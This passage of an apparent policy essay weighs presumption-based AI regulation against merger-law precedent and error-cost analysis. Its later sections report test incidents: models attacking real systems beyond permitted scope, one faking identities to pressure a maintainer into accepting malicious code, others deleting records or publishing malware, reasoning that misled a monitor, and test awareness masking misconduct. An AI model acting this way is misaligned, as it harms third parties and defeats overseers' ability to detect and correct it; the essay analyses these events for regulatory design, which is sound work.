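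They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying base model. An agency could have lowered the threshold quickly, without a new bill. A presumption needs the same flexibility, because an outdated trigger lets dangerous models escape review.

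The weakness of this approach is that someone must still decide when the danger is clear enough to regulate. The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock favour, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, partly solve this problem. For example, a legislature could pass a presumption now that would apply once any model reached a certain score on a hacking test. Such a rule may be needed soon. Winter and Bullock note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal.

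### A hacking model in three steps

Suppose a statute bars the general release of a model if it is reasonably probable that criminals would use it to shut down essential services. The statute presumes this danger when a developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train the model and the model can break into at least half of 20 simulated networks without human help. One model exceeds the compute threshold and breaks into 16 of the networks. No existing law contains this rule, and the example below applies the steps of *Baker Hughes* by analogy.

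The regulator opens its case with the training records and the test result. The companies that supply the computing power could help confirm the records, because large training runs are hard to hide from them. The amount of compute used in training mainly determines which models must be tested, and the test score is the evidence of danger. The regulator should show that the model was not trained on the test networks, that repeated runs gave similar results and that the networks had realistic defences. It also needs some reason to believe that high scores predict real break-ins, such as results from authorised attacks on working networks.

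This step fails if the simulated networks were so poorly defended that success on them predicts little. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may also lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. That failure would be more dangerous and would go unnoticed, because the model would get a low score and no presumption would arise.

Salop distinguishes evidence that undermines a presumption from evidence that offsets it. The developer could undermine the presumption here by proving that the training data contained solutions to the test networks. The score would then measure memory more than skill, and the presumption would disappear.

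The developer could instead accept that the model can hack and argue that its safeguards prevent criminals from using that skill. It might train the model to refuse hacking requests, scan conversations for attacks and check customers' identities. Good evidence would come from outside testers who knew how the safeguards worked, had several weeks to defeat them and still could not complete an attack. A summary by the developer that leaves out the test methods should not be enough.

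Under the sliding scale, a developer needs stronger evidence to rebut a higher score. Suppose that 60 of every 100 models with this score would be dangerous to release, and that safeguard tests are wrong a quarter of the time. By Salop's arithmetic, a good test result would rebut the presumption if wrongly blocking a model and wrongly releasing one are equally harmful. It would not be enough if the model had broken into all 20 networks and 80 of every 100 models with that score would be dangerous. A rebuttal based on safeguards would probably fail at any score if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

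Once the developer has offset the presumption, the regulator must persuade the judge, on all the evidence, that the remaining risk meets the statute's standard. The presumption still carries some weight, but it no longer decides the case. The regulator's best evidence would be that its own testers repeatedly got past the safeguards, using methods a criminal could afford, and then completed an attack. Proof that thieves could easily steal the model's weights would also help. Showing only that safeguards sometimes fail would not be enough.

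The regulator could lose if the developer fixes each gap as soon as testers report it, leaving only outdated evidence by the hearing. The judge would then have to decide whether a series of repaired gaps makes another one likely. The regulator could also lose if criminals can already download an equally capable model, since blocking this one would change little, or if it lacks the staff to test the safeguards properly. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and AI developers face far less oversight.

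If the evidence is evenly balanced, the regulator loses, as the government does under *Baker Hughes*, unless the statute puts the burden of persuasion on the developer.

### A danger that Anthropic could not rule out

The developer Anthropic has already applied a rule of this kind to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. According to the company's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, those safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

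In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. The company was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It later explained that improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out such help to people with a basic scientific education. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out". The company could relax the protections if further tests cleared the model.

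This trigger was more sensitive than the one in the hacking example, because an inconclusive test was enough to set it off. Anthropic could accept that because the consequence was mild. The model went on sale with better protection against theft and with measures aimed narrowly at weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing these safeguards before any of its models required them.

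In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its safeguards met its own standard, much as a developer would when rebutting a presumption. But Anthropic decided for itself whether they did, and the public could read only a redacted version of the report.

A developer that sets its own rules could also change them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and referred to an October 2024 revision. A statute could use the same trigger without letting the developer rewrite it.

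### Proving a negative

One objection is that nobody can prove a model will never cause a catastrophe. Thomas made a similar complaint in *Baker Hughes*, warning against forcing companies "to rebut a probability with a certainty". Winter and Bullock argue that strictly requiring proof of safety would prohibit the most transformative AI for the foreseeable future.

Supporters argue that a developer could rebut the presumption without proving with certainty that its system is safe. On Salop's account, the developer's evidence has to be reliable enough to outweigh the presumption. Drug companies similarly show that particular injuries are rare enough to accept, not that a medicine is harmless.

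A developer could do something similar for hacking. If outside testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat the safeguards and all fail, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This evidence is useful but limited, because a criminal might try thousands of times, or find a trick that the testers never considered and that works every time. The developer would therefore also have to show that it can detect and cut off people who keep trying.

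Whether a developer can rebut a presumption depends partly on its wording. No developer can prove that a model is simply "safe", but testers can work on the hard, narrower question of whether a criminal with $10,000 and a month could use it to shut down a hospital's network. Sometimes testing will be too crude to settle even that question, and a developer with the burden of persuasion will lose through no fault of its own. This is more acceptable if the developer then has to add safeguards, as Anthropic did, than if its model is banned.

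## Can a tendency toward AI harm be measured?

A presumption is useful only if its trigger predicts harm. Merger law's trigger is market concentration, and economists have checked it against the profits and prices of companies for more than fifty years. The main triggers proposed for AI, training compute and capability evaluations, have no comparable record, but events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how well they work.

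### What concentration predicts

Demsetz, an economist at UCLA, began to doubt that high profits in concentrated industries came from weak competition after someone at the University of Chicago remarked that General Motors was the only company making money in the car industry. Essential Scholars (2023) recounts the story in a chapter on Demsetz's work. General Motors was by far the largest American carmaker, so Demsetz reasoned that, if the remark was true, high profits in concentrated industries might come from the better performance of their largest firms.

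The two explanations predict different profits for small firms. Suppose every firm spends $90 to make a product that sells for $100. If the firms coordinate and raise the price to $110, everyone's profit doubles, including that of small firms that only match the new price. If the largest firm instead learns to make the product for $80 and the price stays at $100, only its own profit doubles. Average profit rises in both cases, so the average does not show which one happened. Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries than elsewhere but small firms did not, which fits the second explanation.

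Peltzman (1977) argued that trying to stop an industry from becoming more concentrated could waste resources without helping customers. When a cheaper technology replaces an old one, concentration may increase while prices fall, or at least do not rise, and the remaining firms may still earn high profits.

These findings weakened the case against concentrated industries in general, but a merger judge must decide the narrower question of whether combining two particular firms will raise prices. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, concluded that enforcers screening for this danger should look only at how much a merger raises the HHI, not at the HHI's level.

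A textbook model in which firms choose how much to produce shows why. In that model, a firm's profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1 percent). Let two firms with a share of *s* each merge, and call the elasticity *e*. Each had a margin of *s*/*e*. The merged firm, with a share of 2*s*, wants a margin of 2*s*/*e*, and will leave the price alone only if its costs fall enough to provide the extra margin. As a fraction of the original cost, the saving must be

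(*s*/*e*) / (1 − *s*/*e*)

With an elasticity of 2, two firms with 10 percent each need to cut their costs by about 5 percent, and two firms with 20 percent each by 11 percent. The other firms' shares do not appear in the formula, so the result for the two firms with 10 percent is the same whether they face eight rivals of the same size or a single rival with 80 percent. The HHI rises by 200 points in both markets, to 1,200 in the first and 6,800 in the second, but the 2023 guidelines presume harm only in the second.

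Nocke and Whinston's result covers only price rises that the merged firm would make on its own. The level of concentration may still matter for a separate danger, coordination among the remaining firms. Nocke and Whinston also argued that the thresholds in force in 2022 were probably too lax, unless a merger cut costs by at least 5 percent or something else, such as new competitors, held prices down. The agencies lowered the thresholds in 2023.

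The Federal Trade Commission had already been paying attention to how much a merger raised the HHI. Nocke and Whinston reproduce its figures for mergers it investigated in depth between 1996 and 2011. Where the HHI stayed below 1,800, the Commission took action against none of the 14 mergers that raised it by less than 100 points, 35 percent of those that raised it by 100 to 199, and 61 percent of those that raised it by 300 to 499. The rate was lower for larger rises, but that group had only 11 mergers. These figures show how often the Commission acted, not whether prices later rose.

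An AI regulator could follow the same logic and ask how much one model adds to what criminals can already do. That would fairly measure the model's own effect, but it would miss the combined effect of a long series of small additions, which is what Congress feared from mergers in 1950.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Over long periods, models trained with more compute have been more capable. *Certified Safe* reports that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. A leading model from before 2020 answered 32 percent of the questions correctly on a widely used multiple-choice test, where guessing would have got 25 percent right. By 2024 the best model scored 90 percent, about the same as human experts in their own fields.

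Training methods improved at a similar speed over those years. This raises Demsetz's problem again, since the correlation alone cannot show how much each cause contributed. Better methods also make a fixed threshold go out of date. If methods become four times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold, so the rule would miss some models it was meant to cover. If the largest training runs also quadruple each year, they will by then use 16 times the 10^26 threshold, and the rule would cover many models far behind the frontier that no longer deserve special attention.

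Developers also improve models in ways that may add little to a count of training operations. They can teach a model to reason for longer before it answers, connect it to tools, or let it try a task many times. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length, far surpassed GPT-4, the company's latest model when it wrote its safety policy in 2023, and that o1 also showed dangerous abilities the policy did not cover. Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

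Compute is an even poorer guide to how a model will behave. In a review of several security incidents, Anthropic (2026) compared two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model that had branched from the same point late in training. One version received more training on tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting failure when it cannot succeed honestly. The company rated how readily each version explained away evidence that an action was harmful, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. The released version averaged 4.1 and the alternative 2.8. The two versions probably used similar amounts of compute, so a compute threshold would have treated them alike.

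A measure with these weaknesses is easier to defend when it triggers tests and reports, as it does under most current laws, than when it triggers a ban.

### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it judged the model too good at attacking software. It gave access to selected organisations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their own programs under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic acted on a tendency toward harm, though no law required it to. Outsiders later checked part of the evidence.

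In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a review titled *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and turning that flaw into a working attack (exploiting it).

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into an index and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its closest rival, was two or three months ahead. Anthropic also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview often built attacks that let it run any code on the target, which earlier models had rarely done.

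Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally skilled, and Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, so those tests could no longer separate them. Some comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a far better version. A regulator that had tested only the early version would have underestimated the one in use. A legal trigger based on tests would therefore need to specify which version counts, and somebody would have to replace the tests as models approach the maximum score.

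The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Like profits in concentrated industries, these figures fit two explanations. The model may have been better, or the organisations may have searched more, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits to pay for searching. Searching 3.6 times as hard with equally good tools would have produced the same increase in May if success had risen in proportion.

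Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. A security start-up claimed that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

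Anthropic's decision still looks reasonable on this evidence. If attackers could already find flaws with older models, exploiting those flaws may have been the harder step, and the new model improved most at that step.

Test scores are also a poor guide to how a model would fare against a real target. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But according to the journalist Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The same model poses different dangers to a hospital with good security and one with poor security, but its score does not reflect that difference.

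### An attack that failed

A few months later, an incident in UK AISI's own testing added to the evidence. The institute was running a security exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' safeguards and left the internet connected to see the most the models could do. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the tests within about an hour.

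UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

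The incident shows that a model could do this without anyone instructing it to deceive, a possibility that until recently was largely theoretical. It gives weaker evidence of how often a model would. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly lie between 11 and 35 percent. They were not quite independent, because one run left public notes that later runs found and used. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the model to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. These figures don't give a rate for ordinary use, because ordinary customers use models with the safeguards on.

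The absence of harm is also weak evidence of safety. In *General Dynamics* the Supreme Court accepted post-merger evidence because it showed that one company lacked the coal to compete. Mythos 5 had no comparable limitation. The attack failed because a person was careful, and UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. If maintainers catch 95 percent of such attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 succeeds.

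Supporters of resilience could fairly draw a more hopeful conclusion, since ordinary precautions worked. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious also opened it only in an isolated environment. The incident is as good a reason to spend more on such precautions as it is to restrict models.

Anthropic's other incidents were more than near misses. In four cybersecurity exercises run by an outside partner, its models reached the real internet by mistake and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One model deleted a real company's records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 machines installed it. Anthropic called these and other incidents that summer "valuable warning shots" and admitted that it had seen no warning of misconduct this severe in its pre-release audits.

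Regulators could treat a rise in near misses alone as a trigger, but the count depends on how thoroughly people look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered 481 million and found no others of similar severity. More cases are likely to surface as other organisations check their own systems. In October 2026, for example, AI agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but did not reach any private data, according to *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026).

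### Measuring what a model will do

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often Mythos 5 would pursue the same attack in a simulation with no internet connection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they gave the model a summary of its earlier work, taken from just before the attack, and let it continue. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model still pursued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

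When questioned separately with the same information, the model often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, then attacked anyway when it resumed the task. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a test that only asks a model what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 similar simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Six tried at least once to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own simulation and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person. The table compares the four models for which both groups gave a figure.

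| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK test) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | 39 percent |
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent | 82 percent |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent | 31 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | 33 percent |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate on both tests, but the two rates for Opus 5 differ by a factor of 30. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a model can fake an identity without delivering malicious code. Anthropic also warns that its software tester tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates. A law that required extra safeguards above a rate of 10 percent would cover Opus 5 under one test and exempt it under the other. Merger law avoids this difficulty because everyone calculates the HHI the same way, although lawyers still dispute which firms belong in the market.

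The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is real. They were also much more likely to identify the scenario as a test, and a model that does so may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it treats the situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 2 percent, even though its conduct outside tests has not changed.

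A tester who knew how often the model recognised the test could correct for this. Järviniemi and colleagues estimated that rate in two ways. Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility of such a test in 2 percent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45 percent of the time. The true rate of recognition during the runs could be close to either figure.

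Tests can also overstate a model's tendency toward harm. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues put its rate of attempted delivery at 32 percent, against 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 89 percent of runs, the model's reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take such results seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated while it was attacking a real person.

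UK AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do. A model's ability to recognise a test is also less of a problem when measuring skill than when measuring conduct. A model cannot break into a simulated network by pretending to have the skill, so a high score is good evidence of that skill. A low score is weaker evidence that the skill is missing, because a model that recognised the test might hold back. A regulator could reasonably presume that a model with a high score is dangerous, without treating a low score as proof of safety.

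The investigators also had trouble establishing what the models believed. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because the models mistook those targets for part of a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion, and it regretted relying on their own statements about what they believed. The written reasoning also misled Anthropic's automatic monitor. When Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. After Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half.

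A law modelled on attempted monopolisation would require a judge to decide how to interpret a model's explanations. Under a law modelled on Section 7, evidence of what the model repeatedly does when investigators change the facts would be enough to start a case, regardless of that interpretation.

### Forecasting a catastrophe

Tests can measure smaller dangers, but some of the harms that worry regulators have never happened, so legislators sometimes turn to expert estimates of how likely they are. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that legislators should disregard these estimates.

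They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Scientists can calculate some probabilities from a well-tested theory, but nobody has one for how AI could end in disaster. The third way is personal judgment, but forecasters with good records on elections or wars have shown skill at predicting fairly common events, and that skill may not carry over to a unique one.

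The usual ways of scoring forecasts cannot settle disagreements about the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at about 0.4 percent. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the expert will score 0.0009 and the superforecaster 0.000016, both nearly perfect.

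The gap between the expert's and the superforecaster's estimates could still decide a policy. If a false negative is 99 times as harmful as a false positive, the error-cost threshold for acting is a 1 percent probability of harm. Only the expert's estimate would justify action, and no available record shows which estimate to believe.

This is a strong objection to any law that depends on such a number. It applies less to a presumption based on tests, because officials can rank models by how often they complete attacks without estimating the chance that civilisation ends. Merger judges also decide cases without a percentage, as Bok noted in 1960. But legislators would still have to choose where the presumption begins, which involves a rough view of how likely and how bad the harm is. The objection applies equally to low estimates, so someone who thinks a 3 percent estimate is baseless cannot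 cite a 0.4 percent estimate as reassurance.

Forecasts of AI progress are different because people can check them within a few years. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030.

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, ten years earlier than superforecasters had predicted and five years earlier than experts had. Superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than experts did.

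These errors give some reason to discount the lower estimates of risk that rested on an expectation of slow progress. They do not show that catastrophe is more likely than forecasters thought, because medals and benchmark scores are not harms, and a superforecaster might expect rapid progress and still trust society to cope. The record is also short, and forecasters may now overcorrect.

Both groups underestimated progress, so legislators can allow for the same mistake when timing a law. If experts expect models to reach a dangerous level of skill in three years, a legislature that needs two years to write a rule and hire people to run it should probably start at once.

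## Which mistakes cost more, and do they correct themselves?

Lowering the score at which a model is presumed dangerous holds back more harmless models, and raising it lets more dangerous ones through. Antitrust scholars have compared such mistakes for decades, both in theory and by checking what happened to prices after mergers. The theoretical comparison carries over to AI easily, but similar checks aren't possible because there is no record of AI catastrophes to examine.

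### From two costs to one threshold

The same error-cost threshold applies to AI. If stopping a harmless model causes a loss of *C* and letting a dangerous one through causes a loss of *H*, a regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). A judge who always requires better-than-even odds, the standard Davila applied to Meta's purchase of Within, in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

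The formula holds only if stopping the model removes the whole danger. Often it won't, because a rival may release a similar model a few months later or thieves may already have copied the weights. If stopping the model averts a fraction *a* of the harm, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *aH*). If *H* is 99 times *C* and stopping the model averts a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 1 / 10.9, or about 9 percent.

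| Harm from a false negative | Threshold if stopping averts all the harm | Threshold if it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of a false positive | 50 percent | 91 percent |
| 99 times that cost | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 9,999 times that cost | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |

Dividing *a* by ten has the same effect as dividing *H* by ten. Someone who fears a huge disaster but doubts that a ban would prevent much of it may therefore want as much evidence as someone who expects a moderate disaster and thinks a ban would prevent most of it.

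Both costs also depend on how long a mistake lasts. Easterbrook argues that competition wears down monopolies, which in effect means that *H* shrinks by itself while *C* does not. Whether that holds for AI depends on whether the developer can undo the release.

### A floor under the evidence

The formula gives absurd results when *H* has no limit. Suppose someone thinks a new translation model has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to human extinction, and that extinction would be a billion times as bad as losing the translator. The expected loss from allowing the model is then a hundred times the loss from a ban, so the formula justifies the ban. The same reasoning would justify banning every other model. If *H* is infinite, the threshold is zero and any suspicion justifies a ban.

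Merger law avoids this trap because Warren excluded "ephemeral possibilities" in *Brown Shoe*. According to an analysis of the 2023 merger guidelines from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a probability below 50 percent can still be reasonable. The government must still prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that substantial harm is "more than plausible", so the facts need ordinary proof even though the harm may be less likely than not.

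An AI statute could work the same way, though this is an inference from merger law. The regulator would have to prove something concrete, such as a model's repeated success at breaking into realistic networks, before the size of the possible harm could lower the probability it had to show. Without such facts, an estimate of one in ten million is a guess that could as easily be one in a thousand or zero, and multiplying it by a very large harm does not make it more reliable.

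A minimum evidence requirement could prevent regulators from acting on the first model with a new kind of dangerous skill, because that model may arrive before anyone has evidence about the skill. Regulators can partly address this by requiring less evidence for less burdensome interventions. Requiring a developer to run a test is far less burdensome than banning a model, so weaker evidence can justify it, and the test may supply the missing facts.

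### What happened to prices after mergers

To use the formula well, an enforcer has to know how often each mistake happens. The economist John Kwoka tried to find out in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) by pooling studies of prices before and after completed mergers. Prices rose after 34 of the 42 mergers. The agencies had challenged only 13 of those 34 (a challenged merger can still go ahead, usually after the firms accept conditions), so the other 21 went unchallenged. For hospital and airline deals, the increases reached 10 to 20 percent, according to *Does merger control work?*, an article from Kwoka's university, Northeastern. On these figures, false negatives were common and expensive.

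Vita and Osinski, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies Kwoka had criticised, disputed his findings in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. They argued that his sample was too small and came from too few industries to support a verdict on merger policy as a whole. They also objected that he had not used the standard statistical methods for combining studies, which give precise estimates more weight. Kwoka rejected the criticism, and Vita published a rejoinder. The American Antitrust Institute's *Reviving Merger Control* (2018), which Kwoka wrote, still called for tougher scrutiny of several kinds of merger. It also asked the agencies to study more of their past decisions, which would help address the complaint about limited evidence.

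Economists tend to study mergers that looked suspicious from the start, a deeper problem with the sample that reweighting can't fix. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mergers raise prices, and that researchers study half of those 100 but only 1 percent of the other 900. Of the 59 mergers they study, 50 (85 percent) raised prices, although only 10 percent of all 1,000 did. Kwoka's 81 percent could come from a similar process.

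Blocked mergers are even harder to study because they leave no post-merger prices. A review of completed mergers can find harmful deals that were allowed (false negatives) but not harmless deals that were blocked (false positives). Kwoka's figures may well show that the agencies let harmful deals through, but they can't show how many good deals a stricter policy would have stopped.

### Soup, coffee and a stricter standard

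*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) addresses the first kind of selection by studying all the large deals involving American makers of packaged consumer goods, such as canned soup and instant coffee. It uses price records from shops. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 covers 47 deals and 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017, according to the Kogod School of Business.

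The average price effect of the mergers in this sample was small, between a fall of 0.6 percent and a rise of 1.0 percent depending on the method. This is far from the results in Kwoka's book. But the effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, about a fifth of the mergers would have raised prices by 5 percent or more.

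To estimate errors of both kinds, the three economists built a model of the enforcer's decision. In the model, the agency has only a rough signal of how a merger will affect prices, and it objects if it expects them to rise by more than some threshold. A threshold of 4.8 to 6.3 percent best matches the agencies' actual decisions. With a lower threshold, the agencies would have let through fewer mergers that raised prices, while blocking hardly any more of those that would have lowered them.

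An invented example shows why the second error, blocking a merger that would have lowered prices, stays rare. Suppose the agency's price forecasts are typically off by 3 points in either direction. A merger forecast to raise prices by 5 percent then has only about a 5 percent chance of lowering them. The chance is 16 percent at a forecast of 3 percent, and 37 percent at a forecast of 1 percent. Tightening a lax rule therefore blocks few price-lowering mergers at first, and more as the threshold nears zero.

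Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the main drawback of a stricter threshold was extra work for the agencies. An earlier version of their study estimated that a 5 percent threshold would lead to almost three times as many challenges. That multiple no longer holds because it depended on the earlier version's estimate of the existing threshold, 8 to 9 percent, but the current version still finds a significantly greater burden. This burden is the third term in error-cost analysis, the cost of administering the rule, which the simple formula leaves out. A regulator without enough staff to test models could not apply a 1 percent threshold, even if the arithmetic behind it were sound.

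Their finding is the best available evidence that antitrust has leaned too far toward false negatives. But it comes from groceries and household goods, and it measures prices, not lost inventions or failed companies. The rate of false positives is also estimated by the model, since the blocked mergers never happened and their effects could not be observed.

Part of that team later checked how well economists predict individual cases. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 mergers with computer simulations of them. The simulations usually predicted larger price rises than the ones that followed, but they identified the mergers with large price rises better than the structural presumptions did. A measure can therefore usually overstate danger and still rank cases well. If the same holds for capability evaluations, they could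 be useful triggers for regulation, but a test score might not be a reliable forecast of damage.

### Deals that never reached a regulator

Some false positives happen before an enforcer sees anything, because companies drop deals they expect to be blocked. The Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal* summarises a May 2026 editorial arguing that stricter enforcement reduces the number of deals and changes their form, as firms restructure them to get approval. A very strict policy can therefore have a low prohibition rate. Similarly, if an AI developer shelved a useful medical model because it expected the model to fail a licensing test, no official record would mention it.

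Companies choose which mergers to propose, and this affects how much a false positive costs. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most*, point out that firms propose a merger only if they expect enough profit from it, whether from higher prices or lower costs. Suppose a merger must promise $10 million to be worth proposing. One that brings $9 million from higher prices needs only $1 million in savings, while one that brings $1 million from higher prices needs $9 million. Among proposed mergers, those most likely to raise prices will therefore tend to have the smallest savings. If that is right, blocking them by mistake costs less than their lawyers suggest.

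Critics of strict enforcement also cite case studies. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that several recent challenges by American, British and European regulators destroyed significant economic value. In a separate review of earlier mergers, beginning with Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods, ICLE found that alarming predictions had not come true. These cases show that some predictions of harm are badly wrong, but they have the same weakness as Kwoka's sample because ICLE picked mergers that had attracted dramatic warnings.

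### Instagram, thirteen years later

Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission challenged neither purchase at the time. It sued in 2020, arguing that the company had bought both to remove threats to a monopoly in personal social networking. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the Commission had sued under a provision that covers only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will". Boasberg therefore asked whether Meta still had a monopoly, regardless of its past power. Meta argued that it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. According to Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Boasberg decided the case on the definition of the market and the lack of monopoly power, and did not rule on Meta's argument that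 the purchases had helped consumers.

Someone who favours waiting can argue that if there was a mistake, the market corrected it, because rivals with a different product drew users away from Facebook, whatever its position was in 2012. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram.

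The same facts also fit the opposite reading, in which an independent Instagram would have competed with Facebook for a decade, and users lost better products or more privacy in the years before TikTok arrived. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the merger, so we can't tell from this case whether the Commission's decision not to block it in 2012 was a false negative. But any correction that did come took many years.

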